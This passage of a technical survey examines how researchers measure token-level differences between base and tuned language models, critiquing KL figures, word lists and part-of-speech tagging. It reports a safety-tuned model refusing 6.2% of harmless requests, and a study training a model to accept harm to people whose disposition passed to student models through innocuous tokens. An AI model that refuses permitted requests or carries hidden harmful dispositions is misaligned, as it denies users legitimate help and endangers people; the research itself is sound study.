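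Ouyang and colleagues illustrate the shifts with the word "check", for which they report a KL divergence of 837.9, compared with less than 1 at most tokens. If the unit is nats, the two models' probabilities for at least one token would have to differ by a factor of about e^838 or more. Score differences that large are implausible in ordinary language models, so the value may reflect truncation or a different calculation. It is not a reliable measure of how much more "check" shifted than other words.

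### Testing whether a fact moved

Even a large probability gain for a correct name doesn't show that the guide supplied the fact. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula without α and illustrates it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model has learned that the answer should be a place but hasn't learned which one. The large base model has learned the place but doesn't follow the question. The following probabilities are invented to match that description.

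| Next token | Small untuned | Small tuned | Large base | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Paris | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Boston | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The probability of "Paris" rises by 0.70. Tuning multiplied the small model's probabilities for "Paris" and "Boston" by the same factor, 4.9, so the guide contributed a preference for places over years, while the correct city came from the large model. Any list of content words would still classify the shift as substantive.

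A better test compares the offset for the right answer with the offset for a wrong answer of the same kind:

K = ln(E(right) / A(right)) − ln(E(wrong) / A(wrong))

In the table, K is 0. If tuning had taught the small model the fact, so that it gave Paris a probability of 0.90 and Boston 0.08, K would be 2.4. For names that span several tokens, one can add the tokens' log-probabilities before making the comparison.

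Researchers could apply the test by tuning an expert on documents containing new facts, then calculating K for questions about those facts and for questions about facts that both small models already knew. If K were clearly positive for the new facts and near zero for the old ones, the offset would carry knowledge. The guided model's answers would then show whether the offset was strong enough to override the large model's original predictions. The nearest published case is the news-trained guide for GPT-3.5, though it changed the probabilities of only four answer letters.

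A second comparison, between the guided model and the small expert, shows what the large model adds. The formula at α = 1 can also be written as the expert's distribution multiplied by B(v)/A(v). In the example, this factor is 1.8 for Paris and 0.2 for Boston, so the factual knowledge comes from this factor. Mitchell and colleagues found that the large model needs to change the small tuned model's predictions at only a small share of positions, and those are the places to look for names and facts.

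Liu and colleagues' test scores support their conclusion about chat tuning better than the Δ values do. When GPT-4 judged factual accuracy, combining a large base model with a small chat guide closed nearly 70% of the gap between a small chat model and a large one, averaged over three model families and two sets of prompts. The guide had the same amount of training as the small chat model, so the improvement must have come from the larger model's pretraining.

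## Word lists that separate style from content

KL divergence and probability gains don't show whether a shift affects wording or substance, so researchers label the shifted words by inspecting a word cloud or matching each token against a fixed list. Their labels conflict for some of the most common words, including "but" and "so".

### Two ways to label a token

A word cloud prints frequent words in larger type. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* produces its clouds in four steps:

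1. Collect the tokens whose rank shifted in answers to mathematics problems, for a model trained by reinforcement learning and for one trained by supervised fine-tuning.
2. Count how often each token occurs, pool the counts and keep the 250 most frequent tokens.
3. Draw one cloud for each model.
4. Colour each word as logical or content-specific.

The researchers colour the words last, when they already know which words shifted for which model, so their expectations can influence the colouring. The word cloud also shows each word without its sentence, so "second" looks the same whether it came from "the second equation" or "one second later".

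With a fixed list, the labels come first:

1. Write down the words that belong to each class.
2. Convert every token to a standard form, for example by removing capital letters and the leading space.
3. Look the token up, and put it in a leftover class if it is on no list.
4. Compare the classes by their number of shifts or their average KL.

Labeling tokens with a word list is reproducible, but the labels can still be wrong. A list of whole words misses fragments such as "apolog". Lowercasing the tokens also removes the distinction between "But" at the start of a sentence and "but" within one, although models' predictions often differ more at the start of a sentence.

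### The lists in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) prints its word lists in full. The paper studies on-policy self-distillation, in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student writes its solution from the mathematics problem alone, while the teacher also sees a reference solution. Before training, the two have identical weights, so any difference between them comes from their prompts. The labelling works as it would in a comparison of a base model with a tuned one.

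The style list has 66 words, including "maybe", "wait", "because", "therefore", "but", "or", "second", "check", "method" and "large". The mathematics list has 47, including "larger", "equal", "factor", "equation" and "logarithm". According to the paper's main text, numerals and operators also count as mathematics, although the printed list contains only words.

Some of these choices are hard to defend. In a proof, "because" and "therefore" show which line follows from which, and "or" changes what a statement claims. "Large" can be a condition of a theorem, as in "for large n", yet it counts as style while "larger" counts as mathematics. The mathematics list has many words for powers, logarithms and comparisons but lacks "triangle", "angle", "probability" and "matrix", so much of the subject matter of a geometry problem would fall into the leftover class.

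Zhao and colleagues used the lists to compare average KL(teacher‖student) by class over 10 problems. The Qwen3 models they tested can answer directly or reason at length first, which is called thinking mode. The table shows results for the combination they chose for training, a student with thinking mode off and a teacher with it on.

| Model | Style | Mathematics | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
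| Qwen3-4B | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The difference in mode can't explain the whole gap. With thinking mode off for both, the smallest model still averaged 0.68 on style and 0.12 on mathematics. Across all four combinations and all three sizes, the style average was between 5 and 13 times the mathematics average.

The size of this gap depends on how the word list classifies a few frequent words. Suppose the 1.7B averages come from 100 style tokens and 100 mathematics tokens, and that 40 of the style tokens are connectives such as "because" and "therefore", with an average KL of 1.2. Moving those 40 to the mathematics class changes no probabilities, but it lowers the style average from 0.85 to 0.62 and raises the mathematics average from 0.14 to 0.44. The ratio between the two averages falls from about 6 to 1.4.

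Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that stylistic tokens can dominate the training signal does not follow from high average KL alone, because each class's share of the total also depends on how common it is. If 15% of the tokens were stylistic, 15% mathematical and 70% other, the same averages would give stylistic tokens 39% of the total KL and other tokens 54%.

### A remedy that can reverse the correction

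Zhao and colleagues introduced pointwise clipping, which caps each token's term in the KL(teacher‖student) sum at a fixed threshold so that stylistic tokens don't dominate. In their experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, clipping prevented a collapse in accuracy on the 2024 AIME.

The word lists motivated the clipping, but the clipping doesn't use them. The cap applies to any token with a large term, so it limits both "However" and a correct digit to which the student assigns too little probability.

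*When Clipping Reverses Correction* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the cap can also push the student away from the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives "However" a probability of 0.30 and "So" 0.70, while the student gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The table uses a threshold of 0.05, which is common in later studies.

| | "However" | "So" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms in ordinary KL | 0.33 | −0.18 | 0.15 |
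| Effect of training on the student's score | Rises | Falls | |
| Terms after clipping | 0.05 | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Effect of training on the student's score | Falls | Rises | |

Ordinary KL moves the probabilities of both tokens towards the teacher's. After clipping, the term for "However" is a constant, so making the word slightly more probable no longer reduces the loss. Only the term for "So" can still fall, which happens as "So" becomes more probable. A student that never wrote "However" would reach a total of −0.20, which is lower than the 0 it would get by matching the teacher exactly.

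Huang and colleagues then trained four pairs of Qwen3-4B students, with clipping as the only difference within each pair. The clipped students produced 25 to 450 times as many responses that ended in unbroken repetition as the unclipped ones did. Some of these loops were formatting, such as nested copies of the command that puts a box around the final answer. Late in training, when a passage began to repeat, the clipped students gave the tokens that would break the repetition only 41–70% of the probability that the teacher gave them. The unclipped students gave those tokens about the same probability as the teacher did.

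Most clipped runs also scored lower than their partners on the 2025 AIME. But two of the unclipped runs scored below the starting model even though they rarely looped, so clipping explains only part of the lost accuracy.

These results are compatible with the earlier benefit, because clipping may stabilise a short run but damage a longer one. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained for 100 steps on responses of up to 1,024 tokens, and they warned that longer training could collapse. Huang and colleagues trained for 200 steps with limits of 8,192 or 18,432 tokens, which gave loops more time and room to develop.

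### Teachers near and far in style

Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, address the same problem with a different classification. They apply these rules in order, and the first match decides the label:

1. Empty tokens and white space are style.
2. Digits, arithmetic operators and commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, are task tokens.
3. Words on a short mathematics list, such as "prime", "log" and "sum", are task tokens.
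4. Punctuation and line breaks are style.
5. Connectives, hedges and common function words are style.
6. Everything else is neutral.

With the neutral class, not every word has to be labeled style or task, but the rules still produce odd results. The hyphen that opens a bullet point is a task token because it looks like a minus sign. The "1" of a numbered list is also a task token. "No" is style and "not" is neutral, although either can reverse a claim. "Equal" is neutral, although Zhao and colleagues count it as mathematics.

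Pan and colleagues also give the teacher a correct solution, then measure how much this changes the log-probability of each token the student wrote. The average change was 0.263 for style tokens and 0.083 for task tokens. They call this privilege-induced style drift, because a model that has seen the solution tends to write more briefly and confidently.

To test the effect of correctness directly, they also show the teacher a wrong solution, with the same instructions and the same claim that it is correct. They then subtract the change in log-probability it causes from the change the correct solution causes. Suppose a correct solution lowers the log-probability of "Wait" by 1.2 and a wrong one lowers it by 1.1. The difference is −0.1, so most of the shift comes from having a solution at all. If the correct solution raises the log-probability of "13" by 0.5 and the wrong one lowers it by 1.5,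 the difference is 2.0.

Contrasting with wrong solutions allows "But" to count as style in one place and as substance in another, which a word list can't do. Pan and colleagues average over four wrong solutions because a single one may contain a different mistake from the student's. For Qwen3-4B, adding the contrast raised average accuracy from 74.8% to 78.4% on mathematics and from 61.5% to 68.2% on logic puzzles.

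Pan and colleagues also compared two teachers for the student Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a heavily tuned assistant whose style is far from the student's. The other is Qwen3-4B-Base after reinforcement learning on mathematics with GRPO, and its style is closer to the student's. They ranked the tokens in 400 student responses by KL(student‖teacher), then trained the student with each teacher. The scores are averages over three mathematics competitions.

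| Teacher | Some of the highest-ranked tokens | Teacher's score | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | "The", "If", "Thus", a paragraph break | 34.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO | "3", "subsets", "=(", "1" | 32.5% | 20.7% |

The slightly stronger teacher produced the weaker student. Pan and colleagues suggest that when KL divergence is concentrated on discourse tokens, the student may learn the teacher's writing style rather than its ability.

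The scores support a weaker version of this claim. The student scored 5.1% before training, so its score tripled even with the assistant as teacher. The teachers also differ in more than style. One comes from the same kind of base model as the student, and its predictions may be more useful on text that a base model wrote.

The rankings separate style from content less clearly than the examples suggest. The assistant's top 15 also includes "five" and "qx", while the other teacher's includes a comma. Under the paper's rules, the comma counts as style and "subsets" as neutral, though the discussion describes "subsets" as task-bearing. The assistant's values run from 14.1 to 29.2. If the unit is nats, a KL of 29 means the student's likely tokens were typically trillions of times less probable under the teacher. These extremes are a poor guide to the average training signal.

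A better test would train the student with the assistant while ignoring the positions labelled as style. If the student then performed as well as the one trained by the GRPO teacher, the claim about register would have much stronger support.

### The same words as logic

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* treats many of these words as part of the reasoning. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained one version on correct solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote in thinking mode, and another on correct solutions it wrote without thinking mode. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct answers.

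| Model | Mathematics tests | Tests needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.7% | 45.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Supervised, thinking mode | 49.8% | 21.1% |
| Supervised, no thinking mode | 32.3% | 29.0% |

Reinforcement learning changed the model's predictions less than supervised fine-tuning without thinking mode did. On MATH-500, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after the supervised fine-tuning. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it was 0.019 and 0.283. The average rank shift was 0.98 after reinforcement learning and 10.6 after the supervised fine-tuning. This supervised model improved least at mathematics, so the size of the shift did not reliably indicate how much the model had learned.

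The study illustrates the difference with a puzzle about the weights of imaginary objects, where 15 tokens shifted after reinforcement learning and 390 after supervised fine-tuning. For a request to write a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158. These counts are not adjusted for answer length, and the supervised model's shifted words, such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", suggest a much longer answer. If the puzzle answers had 300 and 8,000 tokens, for example, about 5% would have shifted in each.

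The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning selectively shifts words relevant to the task, while supervised fine-tuning also shifts many irrelevant ones. They count "But" and "So" among the relevant words. Zhao and colleagues and Pan and colleagues classify both words as stylistic, and Lin and colleagues classify "However" the same way.

The 13 visible tokens that shifted in the puzzle after reinforcement learning could illustrate either a precise change to reasoning or a mostly stylistic change, depending on the labels. The tokens are "In", "a", "Now" (three times), "define", "for", "number", "second", "2", a comma, "add" and "This". The researchers single out "define", "add", "second" and "number" as essential logical tokens. Under Pan and colleagues' rules, those four are neutral, "2" is a task token and the other eight are style. Under Zhao and colleagues' lists, "second" and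 the three instances of "Now" are style, "2" is mathematics and the other eight are unclassified.

The supervised model's list for the puzzle also contains "but", "So" and "Therefore". These words may well have been useful in one answer and superfluous in the other, but to find out, someone would have to read each occurrence in its sentence and judge it by the same standard for both models.

### Lists for safety

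*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts in a model that is learning to refuse harmful requests. It again uses self-distillation, but here the teacher's extra information is a prompt that encourages refusal. It labels the pair formed by the student's and the teacher's most probable tokens at a position, rather than a single token.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot | Only the teacher turns towards refusal or safety reasoning | "The" → "But" |
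| Intent | The student performs the task while the teacher assesses it | "make" → "check" |
| Risk | Either token expresses harm, caution or refusal | "illegal", "cannot" |
| Function | Both tokens are grammatical words or punctuation | "the", "of" |
| Consistent | Both models have the same top token | |
| Other | None of the above | |

The lists come from responses to a separate set of harmful requests. A language model such as GPT-4o used written definitions to sort pairs from the 16 positions with the highest KL in each response. A second check removed words tied to particular requests. Each model family has its own lists because cautious wording differs between families.

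Liu and colleagues regard the pivot, intent and risk classes as safety-critical and the other classes as safety-neutral. Roughly 8% of positions held 80% of the KL divergence. The neutral classes made up 71.0% of the tokens at those positions and 51.7% of their KL.

They then tested the classes by training Qwen3-1.7B on each one alone. Before training, the model responded safely to 54.4% of harmful requests, averaged over four tests.

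| Class used for training | Safe responses | Tokens used per response |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot | 78.0% | 0.33 |
| Intent | 89.3% | 0.45 |
| Risk | 83.9% | 1.14 |
| Function | 75.6% | 1.79 |
| Other | 79.1% | 7.13 |
| Consistent | 79.3% | 115.17 |

Intent and risk gave the best results, and the pivot class needed very few tokens. But training on function words alone also raised the safety score by 21 points, and the class "other" did slightly better than pivots, so the supposedly neutral positions carried information about safety. This is probably because training uses the whole distribution at a position, while the label depends only on the two top tokens. The teacher may rank "the" first and still give a refusal word much more probability than the student does.

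When each method selected 2% of the tokens, 90.0% of responses were safe with the safety-critical classes, 85.3% with the highest-KL positions, and 80.4% with random positions. The labels thus identified more useful positions than KL alone, even though the boundary between critical and neutral was not sharp.

### Refusals as a third class

The four studies give different labels to several common words. A dash marks a word for which a study's published examples give no label.

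| Word | Zhao and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | Style | Style | Pivot | Logical |
| so | Style | Style | – | Logical |
| second | Style | Neutral | – | Logical |
| check | Style | Neutral | Intent | – |
| if | Other | Style | – | – |
| cannot | Other | Neutral | Risk | – |

"Cannot" is especially hard to classify. Refusals are formulaic, and a model can learn to say "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that" without gaining or losing any knowledge. This favours treating the words as stylistic, and Lin and colleagues count refusals as part of the assistant manner that tuning adds. But "cannot" also expresses a decision not to answer, so a person who asks for instructions and is refused gets a different outcome rather than the same answer in a different tone.

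Putting words that express decisions, such as refusals, in a separate class keeps the count from depending on whether they are treated as style or content. Suppose 100 shifted tokens comprise 45 discourse markers, 25 refusal words and 30 content words. Style makes up 70% of the shifts if refusal words count as style, but 45% if they count as content. Reporting the three numbers separately lets readers see which tokens are in dispute.

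A list of refusal words can't define the decision class by itself. "A triangle cannot have two right angles" states a fact, and "I'm sorry to hear that" may introduce a full and helpful answer. "Sure" isn't a refusal word, but it belongs in the class when it commits a model to answering a harmful request. An annotator would have to judge from context whether a token commits the response to answering or refusing.

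Decisions also need their own measure of quality. After the full *EOPSA* training, Qwen3-1.7B responded safely to 91.2% of harmful requests, but it also refused 6.2% of harmless ones, up from 0.2%. Counting refusal words as good style or added substance would not show that some of the new refusals were mistakes.

### What a defensible list needs

Researchers should fix the classes and the list before they see which tokens shifted. They can draft the list from one set of responses and apply it to another, as Liu and colleagues did with their separate harmful requests. They should also publish the complete list and the order of its rules, because a token such as "-" can match more than one rule.

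Several people should then label a sample of tokens in context, without knowing which model preferred which token. Raw agreement can be misleading when one class is common. If two annotators each label 70% of tokens as style, they will agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two agree on 80% of tokens, kappa is only (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Low agreement on a word shows that it shouldn't have a fixed label.

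Such words belong in a class called "unclear", which should stay separate from the leftover class for words that nobody has considered. The unclear class also makes it possible to report the share of style as a range. If 200 shifted tokens include 90 labelled style, 60 labelled content and 50 labelled unclear, the share of style lies between 45% and 70%, so the data would not establish that most shifts were stylistic.

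## Part-of-speech and discourse-marker tags

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, preposition and so on. Unlike a word list, it can distinguish the adjective "second" from the unit of time. An analysis based on tags treats function words as a rough stand-in for style and content words as one for substance. Tagging avoids many of the errors of word lists, but some function words change what a sentence claims. Function words are also so common that they can dominate a count of shifted tokens without being especially likely to shift.

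### From tokens to tags

Taggers work on words in sentences, whereas language models work on tokens, so the analysis has to convert between them:

1. Join the tokens of a response into text, and record which characters each token covers.
2. Run the tagger on the whole text.
3. Give each token the tag of the word it overlaps.
4. Group the tags into function words, content words and others.

The tagger needs complete sentences. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) reports that the tagger labelled most isolated tokens as nouns, but concedes that this test is unfair to the tagger. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) gives the example of "purring", which one tokenizer splits into "pur" and "ring". "Ring" looks like a noun on its own, but tagging the whole sentence gives both pieces the verb's tag.

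Some tokens overlap more than one word or symbol. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, give each token the tag that covers most of its characters and drop tokens with no majority. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, count a token under every tag it overlaps, so a token that joins a closing bracket to a colon counts as both, and the class shares can add up to more than 100%. Under either rule, a long name split into several tokens counts several times, so it helps to report results for whole words as well.

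Code needs a different tool because an English tagger would probably label "for" and "in" in a Python loop as prepositions, and so treat these keywords as function words. Li and Merrill use Python's own tokenizer, which separates names, operators, strings and comments, and then sort the names into keywords, built-in functions and identifiers. For web pages and LaTeX, they use small programs that separate commands and markup from ordinary text. Mathematics responses mix prose with formulas, so they need the same separation before tagging.

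Researchers also group the tags differently. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, count everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as function words, so the "13" in "16 − 3 = 13" is a function word, like "the" and "of". Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, put numbers in a third group, as do Li and Merrill. Scheurer and colleagues count interjections as function words, while Li and Merrill count them as content words. If a tagger labels an opening "Sure" as an interjection, whether it counts as style therefore depends only on the grouping.

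Discourse markers need their own class because part-of-speech tags also split them between function words and content words. "But" is a conjunction and so a function word, while "However" is an adverb and usually treated as a content word. Replacing "But" with "However" would therefore look like a substantive change, although the claim stays the same.

### Who uses taggers

Comparisons of base and tuned models mostly rely on word clouds or word lists. *Sparse but Critical* uses word clouds. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which examines how RLVR weights different tokens during training, sorts the vocabulary into eight categories by spelling alone, so "since" and "first" always count as reasoning connectives, even in "since 1998" and "first prize".

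Scheurer and colleagues used a tagger to compare texts rather than models. They measured how well GPT-3 predicted a model's first attempts at summaries, its revised versions and summaries written by people. Other studies compare models by word class, but the models in each pair differ in random seed, architecture or the behaviour that training encouraged. These studies still show what a comparison of base and tuned models has to control for.

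### Function words that change a claim

The invented examples below change only function words, or replace a function word with nothing.

| One version | Other version | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Take all of the tablets | Take some of the tablets | The dose |
| The lump may be cancer | The lump is cancer | The certainty |
| Stop the drug unless the rash spreads | Stop the drug if the rash spreads | The condition for stopping |
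| The wire is not live | The wire is live | Whether the wire is safe |

"All" and "some" are both determiners, and "unless" and "if" are both conjunctions, so even comparing the tags in the two versions would show no change. Conversely, "great" and "question" are content words, but "That's a great question" adds almost nothing to an answer.

A tag grouping can leave negation out of both main classes. The Brown tagset, which Li and Merrill use for prose, marks "not" with an asterisk, and their published grouping lists the asterisk under punctuation. This hardly affects their comparison of architectures, but in a study of tuning, a shift that reverses a claim by adding or removing "not" would be counted as a change in punctuation.

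Hedges are harder to classify because the same word can be polite or informative. In "You may want to add salt", "may" softens a suggestion, but in "The lump may be cancer", it conveys how certain the speaker is. "Perhaps the lump is cancer" makes nearly the same claim as that second sentence, but part-of-speech tags label "perhaps" an adverb and "may" a modal verb.

One solution is to remove negations, quantifiers such as "all" and "some", modal verbs and conditional words from the function class and have people read each shifted case in its sentence, alongside the token the other model preferred. A shift from "may" is often substantive when the other token is "will", but rarely when it is "might".

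### Connectives and their meanings

The Penn Discourse Treebank is the usual reference for tagging discourse markers. It is a collection of newspaper articles in which annotators marked connectives and the relations they signal, such as cause or contrast. It defines 100 types of connective, according to *A PDTB-Styled End-to-End Discourse Parser* (2010).

Spelling alone can't identify discourse markers. Pitler and Nenkova (2009), in *Using Syntax to Disambiguate Explicit Discourse Connectives in Text*, point out that "once" can link two events, as in "Once the water boils, add the rice", or mean "formerly". A word used as a connective can also have several meanings. "Since" gives a reason in "Since n is even, n² is even", but "Since the shop moved, sales have risen" might give a time, a reason or both. "While" can mean "during the time that" or "although".

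Grammatical structure helps to determine whether a word is a connective and what it means. Pitler and Nenkova used it to reach what they reported as the best results at the time on the first task and human-level performance on the second. The 2010 parser adds the neighbouring words and their parts of speech, which help to show whether "and" links two statements or two nouns. *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual*, by Webber, Prasad and colleagues, has a section on connectives whose meaning depends on their part of speech.

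Human-level performance still includes errors, because annotators disagree. A system trained on newspapers may also do worse on bullet points and proofs, so researchers should check a sample by hand. But an imperfect tagger can still improve on a list. Suppose some responses contain 1,000 uses of words that can be connectives, and only 300 of those uses are connectives. If 20% of the true connectives shift and 2% of the other uses do, a list that counts all 1,000 gives a shift rate of 7.4%. A tagger that mislabels 5% of each group would label 320 uses as connectives and give a shift rate of 18%, close to the true 20%.

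A language model could also do the tagging. *DiscoTrack* (2025) tests models on this task in several languages by asking them to copy a sentence and put curly brackets around any connectives. An analyst using this method should check that the copy is exact, or the brackets may not line up with the original tokens.

Tagging in context has a limitation specific to token shifts, because the tagger reads the whole sentence but a next-token distribution depends only on the preceding text. If the tuned model wrote "Since n is even", the tagger can label "Since" as causal, but the base model might have given "Since" a high probability mainly because "Since ancient times" was a likely opening. If the base model's first choice was "While", no tagger can label it reliably until the base model has written a continuation.

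The tag for a relation also doesn't establish whether a shift is stylistic. "The road is wet because it rained" and "The road is wet. It rained." suggest the same cause, so a shift from "because" to a full stop may affect only the wording, whereas a shift to "although" changes the relation itself.

### Three shares and a frequency baseline

Style can seem to dominate because most shifted tokens are function words, even when function words shift at the same rate as other tokens. For example, if 750 of a response's 1,000 tokens are function words, and so are 45 of its 60 shifted tokens, both classes shift at a rate of 6%.

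| | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 750 | 250 |
| Shifted tokens | 45 | 15 |
| Share of all shifted tokens | 75% | 25% |
| Share of the class that shifted | 6% | 6% |
| Mean KL at shifted tokens | 0.4 nats | 2.0 nats |
| Share of total KL | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The last row assumes that unshifted positions contribute no KL. In this response, most of the shifted tokens are function words, but function words are no more likely to shift than content words, and most of the divergence is at content words. A paper that reports only one of these figures can mislead readers even if the figure is correct.

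A class's enrichment is its shift rate divided by the overall shift rate, or equivalently, its share of the shifted tokens divided by its share of all tokens. Both classes here have an enrichment of 1, which means that their tokens shift as often as the average token.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) publish all of these figures except KL for two models trained from Qwen3-32B. They trained one to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid that risk, using opposite endings to the same 22 scenarios. Both models then answered ordinary science questions. A position counts as divergent if the model that wrote the response would choose the token in the text and the other model would choose a different one. About 2% of positions diverged in each model's responses.

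| Text written by | Class | Share of the class that diverged | Enrichment | Share of divergent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting model | Symbols | 0.94% | 0.47 | 20.0% |
| | Function words | 2.54% | 1.26 | 26.8% |
| | Content words | 3.00% | 1.49 | 53.2% |
| Harm-avoiding model | Symbols | 1.10% | 0.56 | 23.8% |
| | Function words | 4.46% | 2.26 | 50.4% |
| | Content words | 1.45% | 0.74 | 25.9% |

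In the harm-accepting model's text, content words account for twice as many divergent tokens as function words, mostly because the text contains more content words. Dividing each class's share of divergent tokens by its enrichment shows that about 36% of all tokens were content words and 21% were function words. Content words diverge at a slightly higher rate, but the rates are almost equal under a stricter definition that also requires the token to differ from the original model's top-ranked token (enrichment is 1.39 for content words and 1.38 for function words). In the harm-avoiding model's text, function words diverge three times as often as content words, and they still diverge more often under the stricter definition.

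Divergence rates for single words vary even more. In the harm-accepting model's responses, "the" diverged 454 times, but that was only 0.4% of its occurrences. "How" diverged at 35% of its occurrences. "Not" diverged at 4.2%, about twice the overall rate, which is a reason to read those sentences before classifying the shifts as stylistic.

These function words may have affected how models trained on the responses behaved. Tang and Yen trained smaller models on each large model's responses, and the students differed in how often they avoided harm. Leaving the divergent positions out of training cut the difference from 23.5 percentage points to 9.5 for one student model, and from 27.7 to 19.6 for another. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce it much in either case. None of the 40 most frequent divergent tokens from either large model was related to harm or safety.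 The experiment removed divergent tokens of all classes together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from function words.

### Differences that appear without tuning

Some word classes vary more than others between any two models, so equal rates are not always the right expectation. Fehlauer and colleagues compared small models with the same design and training data but different random seeds. KL between them was higher at nouns, verbs and adjectives than at determiners, pronouns, prepositions and modal verbs. A regression controlling for word frequency supported this result.

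If tuning produces higher KL at content words, some of that difference may therefore not reflect new knowledge. Higher KL at function words is more surprising, because KL is usually higher at content words. The seed comparison probably overstates the background variation for a tuned model, which starts from the base model's weights. A closer baseline would be two copies of one base model, tuned on the same data with different seeds.

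Predictability explains part of the pattern. *Information from coincidences* (2026) measured how strongly predictions from different stretches of preceding text agreed on the next token. Agreement was highest for particles, prepositions, punctuation, conjunctions and pronouns, and lowest for content words. But it was also among the lowest for auxiliary verbs, as in "has been", and the paper attributes the differences to how predictable a token is rather than to its grammatical class. The sample of 40 tokens illustrates the problem but is too small to measure it well.

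Which class of token diverges also depends on what information one model has and the other lacks. In the self-distillation study by Zhao and colleagues, the teacher had a written solution, and KL was highest at style words. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) instead gives the teacher extra visual context. In its examples, KL was concentrated at object names, directions and numbers, and was close to zero at function words. Teacher and student shared the same weights and read the same response, so the divergence must come from the visual context. Comparing models token by token therefore does not always produce high KL at style words.

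### Raw gaps and controlled gaps

Li and Merrill provide a good model for separating word class from frequency and difficulty. They compared Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, with Olmo Hybrid 7B, which replaces some of the transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers that update a running summary of the text. Both models read the same existing documents, so neither had the advantage of having written them. For each token x, they calculated the gap:

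Δ = ln P(x under the hybrid) − ln P(x under the transformer)

In a study of tuning, the tuned model would replace the hybrid and the base model would replace the transformer. A positive Δ would then mean that tuning made the token more probable. Unlike KL, Δ compares the models' probabilities only for the token that appears in the text, and it can be negative.

The raw average gap was 0.0384 nats for content words and 0.0238 for function words, so the hybrid's advantage was about 61% larger at content words. These averages describe the actual text, but they don't show whether word class causes the difference.

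The second analysis uses a regression to estimate how the gap varies with word class. It controls for the source of the text, the token's position in its word and in the document, its frequency, the distance to its last occurrence, its difficulty, and whether it completes a sequence of up to four tokens that appeared earlier. With these controls, the gap was still above the overall average for content words and below it for function words.

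A hypothetical example shows what such controls can reveal. Suppose tuning changes difficult positions by 0.50 nats and easy ones by 0.05, whatever the word class. If 60% of content words and 20% of function words are at difficult positions, the average change is 0.32 nats for content words and 0.14 for function words. Content words seem to change more than twice as much, but comparing positions of the same difficulty removes the difference.

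The control for repeated text is especially useful with a forced prefix, because without it the second mention of a fact could be mistaken for independent evidence that the base model knew it. In Li and Merrill's data, the gap between the models almost disappeared on long repeated sequences.

Their measure of difficulty, the average of the two models' losses, would not transfer well to text that the tuned model wrote. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If the tuned model gives nearly every token in its own response a probability close to 1, its loss is almost zero. Δ, the gap between the two losses, is then almost equal to the base model's loss, and the average is about half of that, so the regression would be explaining Δ with roughly Δ/2. The base model's entropy or a third model's loss would be a safer control.

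Li and Merrill prove that, once the class of the next token is known, ideal use of further context can reduce the expected loss by at most the logarithm of the number of tokens in that class. The limit is 0.69 nats for a class of two tokens and 9.2 nats for a class of 10,000. One good predictor can therefore beat another by more on nouns than on articles. The limit doesn't apply to the KL divergence between a base and a tuned model.

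Class averages can still hide exceptions. The word "there" in phrases such as "there is" belongs to a tiny grammatical class, but it remained unusually favourable to the hybrid after the controls. Li and Merrill suggest this is because it often introduces something new. In the proxy-tuning study's phrase "There is no scientific", the word also has a minor grammatical role, but it opens a denial.

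Analysts can also select positions by several properties at once. Li and Merrill kept only unrepeated tokens from the ten content tags on which the hybrid had the largest advantage. This raised the largest gap during training between two smaller models from about 0.06 to 0.12 nats. A similar filter could help analysts find facts that a model gained through tuning.

### Counting features in finished text

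Another approach counts stylistic features in what each model writes on its own, regardless of position. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) uses text-matching rules to count 24 features, including headers, semicolons and phrases such as "in conclusion". The abstract mentions 17 models, but the results cover 13. Each wrote 1,000 texts in response to 15 essay prompts. A feature's amplification ratio is its frequency in these texts divided by its frequency in a sample of mostly human writing.

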